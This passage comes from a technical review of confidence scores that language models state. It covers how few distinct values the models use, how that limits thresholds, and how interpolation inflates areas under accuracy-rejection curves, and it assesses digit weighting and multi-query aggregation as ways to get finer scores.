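More varied replies are useful only if the variation relates to whether the answers are right. Dai and Wang argue that it does, and recommend the scale from 0 to 20. Their main evidence is a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which normally applies to tasks with two classes. The starting point is d′, which measures how well someone tells the classes apart. For film reviews it would be

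d′ = z(share of positive reviews labelled "positive") − z(share of negative reviews labelled "positive")

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Meta-d′ is usually defined as the value of d′ that would produce the observed confidence ratings if the rater had used all the information behind the labels. The ratio meta-d′ ÷ d′ is 1 if confidence draws on all of that information and lower if some is lost.

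Dai and Wang define the two measures differently. As printed, both are

z(share of right answers with confidence above a cut) − z(share of wrong answers with confidence above the cut)

The calculations of meta-d′ and d′ differ only in the cut applied to the confidence score. For meta-d′, the cut is 0.9 or 0.95, after rescaling confidence to run from 0 to 1. For d′, it is the model's "own Type-1 decision criterion", which the paper doesn't specify. If the two cuts are the same, the ratio is always 1. If they differ, the ratio compares the confidence score at two cuts and doesn't involve how well the model performs the task. The appendices contain no other definition.

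The table shows how the results differed between the 0–100 and 0–20 scales. The d′ column isn't in the paper and comes from dividing meta-d′ by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

| Model | meta-d′ | Ratio | d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.84 → 1.92 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 2.00 → 2.02 | 0.08 → 0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.65 → 1.73 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 2.01 → 1.94 | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.51 → 1.62 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 1.94 → 1.93 | 0.13 → 0.11 |
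| Llama 4 Scout | 1.52 → 1.55 | 0.76 → 0.83 | 2.00 → 1.87 | 0.13 → 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.42 → 1.52 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 1.92 → 1.92 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.22 → 1.34 | 0.62 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 1.97 | 0.17 → 0.15 |

The ratio rose for all six models and for Llama 3 8B, an older model that Dai and Wang added as a check. The average over the seven models was 0.70 on the scale from 0 to 5, 0.77 from 0 to 10, 0.82 from 0 to 20, 0.77 from 0 to 50 and 0.76 from 0 to 100. The gain persisted when they added randomness to the output or reworded the prompt.

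However, it is unclear what the ratio measures. On the scale from 0 to 100, d′ lies between 1.92 and 2.01 for every model, although accuracy ranges from 0.68 to 0.81 and AUROC from 0.74 to 0.88. If d′ measured the ability behind either score, it should vary more. For Llama 4 Scout, most of the rise in the ratio comes from a fall in d′, even though the model's accuracy hardly changed.

Meta-d′ depends heavily on the cut, so its rise of 0.03 to 0.12 may not reflect better separation of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 95 or 100 to 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, including 100 to 40% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones. For the same replies, a cut at 0.9 gives a meta-d′ of 0.84 and a cut at 0.95 gives 1.39.

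The results tables omit the cut used for high confidence, and the same cut divides the replies differently on each scale. With a cut at 0.9, the replies 19 and 20 count as high confidence on the scale from 0 to 20, but only 10 does on the scale from 0 to 10. A small change in meta-d′ could therefore come from where the replies fall relative to the cut.

The ECE avoids this problem, and it fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for all six models, but the size of the drop depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, the ECE on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.115 to 0.082 for Llama 4 Maverick. With ten bins holding equal numbers of questions, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048 and from 0.078 to 0.075. Neither kind of bin is clearly right for such data, because bins can hold equal numbers only if some questions with the same confidence go into different bins. The AUROC on both scales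 would be better evidence, but the paper gives it only for the 0 to 100 scale, so the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale is possible but unproven.

### Why the values are few and round

Models may use few distinct confidence values because the items are easy. A classifier that is almost always right can reasonably give almost every item the same high number. This can't be the main reason in Dai and Wang's data, because the models were right much less often than their most common value implied. Gemini was right on 79% of the questions to which it gave a confidence of 100.

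A comparison between datasets also suggests that easy questions do not cause the concentration, since it did not weaken on harder ones. All six models were less accurate on TruthfulQA than on MMLU, by 9 to 14 percentage points, but each used its most common value slightly more often on TruthfulQA. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 40.8% of the MMLU questions and 42.4% of the TruthfulQA questions.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate people, who also tend to state their confidence in round numbers. They cite earlier research that found similar patterns in the text used to train such models. This explanation fits the common values, since "95% sure" is a more ordinary phrase than "93% sure". But the evidence shows only that the models' answers resemble human usage, because the researchers didn't test whether changing the training text changes those answers.

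Dai and Wang favour the explanation that models are biased towards certain number tokens. They examined the probabilities two open models assign when writing the confidence number. On the scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability for Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% for Qwen3-235B. On the scale from 0 to 20, the figures were 67.3% and 69.8%. Dai and Wang attribute the bias to how often these numbers occur in training text, but they didn't measure this. With randomness turned off, a model writes the most probable number, so these probabilities are largely another measure of the pattern they are meant to explain.

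Models also favour multiples of five on irregular scales, such as 3 to 38, which gives some support to the idea that they have a general preference for round numbers. Stock phrases about confidence can't explain this pattern, because nobody habitually rates confidence on such a scale. But models may well have learned the general preference from people too, so the two explanations overlap, and the experiments don't separate them.

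Neither explains why the most common value differs between models. Llama 4 models mostly wrote 90, GPT-5.2 95 and Gemini 100, while the two Qwen3 models differed from each other. Later training may play a part. Miao and Ungar cite earlier work for the view that training a model to follow instructions pushes its stated confidence towards the top of the scale. In their own tests, average stated confidence was about 60 to 67% for the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B and 88% for the instruction-trained version. These averages don't show how many distinct values each version used, but there are fewer round numbers available when answers stay near the top of the scale.

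### Whether the prompt design changes the count

No published study appears to have counted the distinct confidence values that joint and separate prompts produce with the same model and items. Miao and Ungar used both kinds of prompt but compared the models' activations, not the number of distinct values. Marashian and colleagues used only separate prompts, and asking for a number from 0 to 1 may encourage answers with a single decimal place. Their 11 distinct values are therefore not evidence that separate prompts give coarser scores than joint ones.

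Yang and colleagues come closest to comparing prompts. They tested 17 joint prompts on 11 models and ten question-answering datasets, and plotted the number of distinct values for each prompt. Two of the prompts form a pair, one with chain of thought and one without. Yang and colleagues show these counts only in charts and don't discuss the difference within the pair, but they do note that most models produced heavily concentrated scores.

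Worked examples in a prompt can also distort the count. Some of their prompts included examples with confidence scores such as 47, 89 and 24%. Gemma 1.1 2B, a very small model, often copied these numbers, so the researchers removed every reply that matched an example. Otherwise, the copied numbers could have made the replies look more varied.

In Xiong and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 100% every time when prompted with chain of thought. With a plain joint prompt, its AUROC was 0.81, so it must have used at least two values. This comparison covers only one old model and one set of mathematics problems. GPT-4 also got nearly all the problems right with chain of thought, so it may have used a single value because they were easy.

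Dai and Wang's data are similarly suggestive. Their prompt asked for a written solution only on the mathematics problems, and all six models used fewer distinct values on those problems than on either of the other two datasets, even though the mathematics set was the largest. But the questions also differed, so the written solutions may not have caused the difference.

A simple, direct test would collect confidence in the same labels for a few thousand film reviews with a joint and a separate prompt, each with and without reasoning, and all on the same scale. Comparing the number of distinct values, the share of answers that use the three most common values, and the entropy would then show whether the prompt design changes how many values the model uses or only how often it uses each one.

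## What few values do to thresholds and metrics, and how to get finer scores

A threshold treats all items with the same confidence alike. With the ten film reviews from the first section, a user can accept either the eight at 0.95 or all ten, but not seven or nine.

### How many thresholds a score allows

Suppose a model uses V distinct confidence values, and a user accepts every item whose confidence is at least τ. Raising τ changes the accepted set only when τ passes one of the V values, because no items lie between them. The user can therefore choose among at most V non-empty sets, including the full set. If the software offers only K fixed thresholds, the limit is the smaller of V and K, as Sun and colleagues point out. The 15 to 28 values that Dai and Wang counted thus allow at most 28 such sets, many of which differ by only a few items.

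Order-preserving recalibration can't separate items that have the same confidence, so it adds no new places to set a threshold. If f is strictly increasing, c ≥ τ exactly when f(c) ≥ f(τ), so a threshold of f(τ) on the recalibrated scores selects the same items as τ does on the original scores.

One result from Sun and colleagues looks like an exception, but it depends on rounding and a fixed list of thresholds. They took token probabilities from two models and counted distinct values after rounding to four decimals. Between 65 and 94% of the confidences were above 0.99, where rounding merges many of them. For example, 0.99991 and 0.99994 both round to 0.9999. Temperature scaling with T = 3 before rounding turns them into 0.9571 and 0.9623, which stay distinct. With a fixed list of 200 thresholds, scaling raised the share of items that GPT-4o mini could label at an error rate of 5% from 0–5%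 to 63–75%. The original probabilities were distinct before rounding, so a user who could set exact thresholds would have gained nothing from scaling.

A user who needs to refer a set number of items to a person can split a tied group at random. For example, to refer five of the ten film reviews, the user can refer the two at 0.60 and three chosen at random from the eight at 0.95. The expected accuracy of the five accepted reviews is 87.5%, the same as for all eight.

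### Eight values on a set of film reviews

Merdjanovska and colleagues measured these effects on four classification datasets with fixed labels:

- SST-2: 872 film-review sentences, two labels
- SST-5: 2,210 film-review sentences, five labels
- Yahoo Answers: 6,000 question titles, ten topics
- Amazon ESCI: 8,604 pairs of a shopping query and a product, four degrees of match

They tested Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old, mainly with the joint prompt from the first section.

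On SST-2, Qwen used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. More than half of its replies were 95%. On the other datasets it used at most 12 values.

Suppose a user wants at least 98% of the accepted labels to be right. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the reviews and gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next threshold rejects 39.7% and gives 98.7%. The user has to refer another 140 reviews to people because no threshold lies between the two.

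The size of this jump depends partly on the chosen target. The lower threshold accepts about 665 reviews, and about 14 of them have wrong labels. With one fewer mistake, accuracy would have passed 98% and the user could have used that threshold. With a target of 97.5%, the gap between the thresholds would still exist, but it wouldn't matter because the lower one would meet the target.

### Why straight lines inflate the area

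To compare confidence scores over all thresholds at once, researchers often use the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the accepted items against the share rejected. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, start the curve at the classifier's accuracy with nothing rejected and end it, by convention, at an accuracy of 1 with everything rejected. They used conventional classifiers that output probabilities, so their curves had many points.

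The area under the curve summarises it in one number, where higher is better. With few distinct values, the result depends on how one fills the gaps between points. Write r for the share rejected at each threshold and a for the accuracy there, ordered from the lowest threshold to the highest and ending with r = 1 and a = 1:

- stepwise: sum of a_i × (r_(i+1) − r_i)
- straight lines: sum of (a_i + a_(i+1)) ÷ 2 × (r_(i+1) − r_i)

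The stepwise calculation holds accuracy constant until the next threshold. Interpolating with straight lines counts a gradual improvement that no threshold can achieve.

For the ten film reviews, the curve has the points (0, 0.80), (0.2, 0.875) and (1, 1). The stepwise area is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.860, and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.918. The table compares this score with two others for the same ten labels. One is constant, and the other gives every review a different value, with the two wrong labels ranked fifth and ninth from the top.

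| Score | AUROC | Area, straight lines | Area, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.800 |
| Two values | 0.6875 | 0.918 | 0.860 |
| Ten values | 0.6875 | 0.904 | 0.894 |

When straight lines join the points of the curve, the constant score gets nearly the same area as the ten-value score, although it contains no information about which labels are right. Its curve has one real point, (0, 0.80), and a line from there to (1, 1). Its stepwise area is 0.800, the classifier's accuracy.

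Most of the inflation comes from the last line, which runs from the highest threshold to (1, 1). It is longest when many items share the top value. This explains what happened to agreement among four samples in Merdjanovska and colleagues' comparison. That score has at most four values, and it fell from first place to last for both models:

| Source of confidence | Qwen3-32B: straight lines → stepwise | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: straight lines → stepwise |
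|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 → 0.683 | 0.814 → 0.703 |
| Stated percentage | 0.758 → 0.713 | 0.801 → 0.771 |
| Top-k prompt, k = 2 | 0.757 → 0.731 | 0.795 → 0.775 |
| Average of four stated percentages | 0.741 → 0.734 | 0.795 → 0.790 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 → 0.723 | not available |

Averaging four stated percentages rose from fourth place to first for Qwen and from third to first for Claude. Token probabilities have so many distinct values that the choice makes no difference for them.

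#### Other ways to handle ties

Straight lines between points are valid on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve but too optimistic on a precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain that a user can reach any point on a line between two ROC points by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the two classifiers. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, doesn't follow a straight line because the number of positive predictions changes between the points. In their extreme example, straight lines give an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.50, when the correct value is 0.031. Accuracy among accepted items has the same problem, since the number of accepted items changes too.

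Stepwise calculation slightly understates a coarse score's area if the user is willing to split tied groups at random. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected error rate under random ordering within each tied group, which gives an area of 0.863 for the two-value score above. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws straight lines between thresholds but keeps the error rate constant beyond the highest one, which would give 0.868. Both are close to the stepwise 0.860 and far from 0.918, so how a method treats the region beyond the highest threshold matters more than how it fills the smaller gaps.

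Merdjanovska and colleagues traced the problem to `auc()`, a general function in the Python library scikit-learn that joins points with straight lines. Several research projects use it to calculate the area. The library has dedicated functions for AUROC and for the area under the precision–recall curve, but none for accuracy against rejection.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes similar faults in earlier code. One program treated every item as its own threshold, so the arbitrary order of tied items added noise to the result. Another let the error rate drop to zero after the last threshold, which favoured scores with a large top group. Areas under the curve from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers handle ties and the curve's end the same way.

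#### With reasoning, and on a scale from 0 to 9

Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated the tests with reasoning turned on. The table shows how the results for a stated percentage changed. The last row gives the area for random confidence scores, which is close to the classifier's accuracy.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B: off → on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of five commonest values | 92% → 89% | 96% → 90% |
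| AUROC | 0.661 → 0.659 | 0.691 → 0.707 |
| ECE | 0.235 → 0.217 | 0.184 → 0.182 |
| Stepwise area | 0.713 → 0.739 | 0.771 → 0.794 |
| Stepwise area, random scores | 0.652 → 0.674 | 0.665 → 0.716 |

With reasoning, the confidence scores remained almost as concentrated as before. The area rose for both models, but so did accuracy, and AUROC hardly changed. So on these classification tasks, reasoning mostly improved the labels and did little for the ranking. It also lowered the AUROC of Qwen's label token probability from 0.623 to 0.529, probably because a model that has already reasoned its way to a label gives it high probability whether it is right or wrong.

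They also tried a scale from 0 to 9. On SST-2, Qwen used seven values, mostly 8 and 9. Over the four datasets, the five most common values covered 99% of replies for both models, but the stepwise area barely changed (from 0.713 to 0.716 for Qwen and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude). The models had made little use of the extra values on the 0 to 100 scale.

### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

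When a model writes "95", it discards information. It may have been almost certain to write 9 as the first digit, or it may have come close to writing 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues recover this information by replacing each digit with its average, weighted by token probability:

confidence = sum over digits d of 10d × P(tens digit = d) + sum over digits d of d × P(units digit = d)

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2:

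- tens: 90 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3 = 87
- units: 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 4
- confidence: 87 + 4 = 91

For another review, the tens digit might be 9 with probability 0.98 and 8 with probability 0.02, and the units digit 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The weighted confidence is 89.8 + 4.5 = 94.3. The model would write "95" for both reviews, but the weighted scores differ, so a threshold can separate them.

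The formula assumes that the two digits are independent, which isn't quite true. The model computes the probabilities for the units digit after it has written the 9, and they might be different after an 8. If 5 and 0 were equally likely after an 8, the exact average would be 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 82.5 = 90.55 instead of 91. Calculating the exact average would require another run of the model for each possible tens digit. The error is small when one tens digit has most of the probability. In this example it can't exceed 1.5 points.

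The method also assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token, and the formula covers only two digits, so it can't handle 100. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to state confidence, treats each whole number from 0 to 100 as one token and reads 101 probabilities at a single position. Averaging the numbers, weighted by these probabilities, would not require assuming that the digits are independent, but it works only for models that have a single token for each number.

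#### What the weighting gains

The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over the four datasets, without reasoning. The last column compares the token count with that of a prompt that asks only for the label.

| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE | Stepwise area | Share of five commonest values | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.713 | 92% | 1.7× |
| Stated percentage, digits weighted | 0.670 | 0.234 | 0.736 | 1% | 1.7× |
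| Average of four stated percentages | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.734 | 45% | 6.8× |
| Top-k prompt, k = 2 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.731 | 93% | 2.3× |

Weighting raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to between 630 and 2,227. On SST-2, a user could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. The area rose by 0.023 without using extra resources.

Weighting raised AUROC by only 0.009, despite the larger number of thresholds. The top-k prompt still had a higher AUROC and a better ECE, even though its scores were hardly more varied than the plain percentages. Weighting mostly refines the order the model had already given (weighted and plain scores had an average rank correlation of 0.89) and does not reduce overconfidence.

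Fan and colleagues found a larger gain with similar weighting on Qwen3-8B, though on mathematics and programming problems rather than classification. The model solved each problem, analysed what might be wrong with its solution, and then wrote a confidence such as 0.8. Weighting raised AUROC from 0.644 to 0.765 on mathematics and from 0.690 to 0.782 on programming, but ECE stayed very poor, at 0.442 and 0.389. Part of the larger gain probably arose because Fan and colleagues generated replies with some randomness, which made the written number a random draw that weighting could average out, whereas Merdjanovska and colleagues turned randomness off.

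Their own method trains the model to end its reply with one of two special tokens, for high or low confidence. The score is the probability of the high-confidence token relative to the low-confidence one. The method gave 372 thresholds on mathematics and 932 on programming, compared with 10 to 34 when the model stated its confidence as a number. It requires training the model as well as reading its token probabilities.

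#### Who can use it

Digit weighting depends on token probabilities, which many services don't provide. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter returned them. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI returns none for GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never returned any. Twenty tokens should usually be enough, since there are only ten digits.

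Users' reports suggest that access to token probabilities also depends on settings. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted them for classification labels reported getting them with reasoning turned off, but not when the service enforced a JSON format. *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A user who plans to weight digits by their probabilities should therefore test the exact model, provider and reply format first.

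### Good ranking with six levels

Sun and colleagues studied the case where users see only text. They tested nine models on three two-class tasks: answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and answering yes/no questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA). They dropped two model-dataset pairs in which the model often broke the reply format, leaving 25.

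A single stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the items shared the most common level. GPT-5 nano gave the same confidence to every item in all three datasets.

The ranking was nevertheless good for most models. Sun and colleagues converted confidence to class probability and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which they call PR-AUC. Random scores get a PR-AUC equal to the share of positive items, here 0.62 to 0.66, so they rescaled it:

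normalised PR-AUC = (PR-AUC − share of positives) ÷ (1 − share of positives)

A value of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 25 pairs averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95. Like an AUROC computed from P(positive), this measure doesn't show whether the model gives its mistakes lower confidence.

### What ten queries buy

One can get a finer score without token probabilities by querying the model several times and combining the answers. Sun and colleagues tried two versions with ten calls per item. In the first, the model answered ten different sub-questions, such as whether the two sentences share many words, and scored each from 0 to 1 with a short explanation. In the second, it answered ten paraphrases of the original classification prompt. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples then combined the ten scores into one class probability.

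With sub-questions, the median number of levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest tied group shrank from 58% of the items to 3%. The number of levels rose in 22 of the 25 pairs. The three exceptions were the pairs with GPT-5 nano, which still had one level.

More levels rarely meant better ranking. PR-AUC improved in only 4 of the 25 pairs with sub-questions and in 9 with paraphrases. These six pairs show how much the effect varied:

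| Model and dataset | Accuracy of one call | PR-AUC: one call | Ten sub-questions | Ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MNLI | 0.660 | 0.799 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MNLI | 0.723 | 0.851 | 0.776 | 0.901 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 0.854 | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4o mini, BoolQ | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.971 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, PubMedQA | 0.906 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 0.960 |
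| Claude Haiku 4.5, BoolQ | 0.920 | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.965 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that aggregation helps weak models and can hurt strong ones. But among pairs with accuracy below 85%, every improvement came on MNLI, so the benefit may depend on the task as much as on the model being weak. The harm to strong models comes almost entirely from sub-questions. In the published results for pairs above 90% accuracy, PR-AUC changed on average by about −0.08 with sub-questions and by almost exactly zero with paraphrases.

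Unlike the single stated confidence, the regression is also trained on labelled examples, and it can change the predicted label. Some of Llama's large gain on MNLI may therefore come from this training and not from the extra queries. The training required at least 155 labelled examples.

The extra levels brought no overall advantage for selective prediction. Sun and colleagues calculated the area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better. The single stated confidence had the lower area in 12 pairs and the combined sub-questions in 10. The finer score lets a user set the referral rate more exactly, but the accepted labels are about as likely to be wrong as with the single confidence. Ten calls per item are therefore hard to justify unless the exact rate matters.

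#### Averaging without labelled examples

A plain average of the ten scores did badly. On MNLI, its PR-AUC was 0.462 for sub-questions and 0.587 for paraphrases, both below the level of random scores. A high score on a sub-question can be evidence for either class. The positive class was "doesn't follow", so a high score for "the second sentence follows from the first" is evidence for the negative class. The regression can learn a negative weight for such a question, but an average counts every high score towards the positive class. This explanation shouldn't apply to paraphrases of one prompt, unless some of them reversed the question.

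Averaging works better when every call uses the same prompt. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, the average of four stated percentages had a higher AUROC than a single one for both Qwen (0.678 against 0.661) and Claude (0.705 against 0.691), and needed no labelled examples. Averaging also halved the share of replies at the five most common values, but used about four times as many tokens as asking for one percentage.

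### Asking for more decimals

The simplest idea is to ask the model for more decimal places, such as 0.953 instead of 0.95. Sun and colleagues tried this on six model-dataset pairs, and PR-AUC fell in all six. It fell from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o mini on PubMedQA, and from 0.968 to 0.822 for Llama 3.1 70B on MNLI.

They explain the falls by saying that the extra digits are noise. Noise could explain a lack of improvement, but not falls of this size. If a model wrote 0.953 and 0.951 where it had written 0.95 twice, the third decimal could only reorder items that had been tied. A PR-AUC of 0.580 is worse than random scores would give, so the new prompt must also have changed the first two decimals or the labels. For example, the model may have begun to give the probability of the positive class instead of its confidence in the label. The usual conversion would then reverse the order of the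 items it labelled negative.

Breaking ties at random doesn't help either. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to the single stated confidences, the share of items the model could label within the permitted error rate stayed the same in 17 of the 18 pairs they tested.
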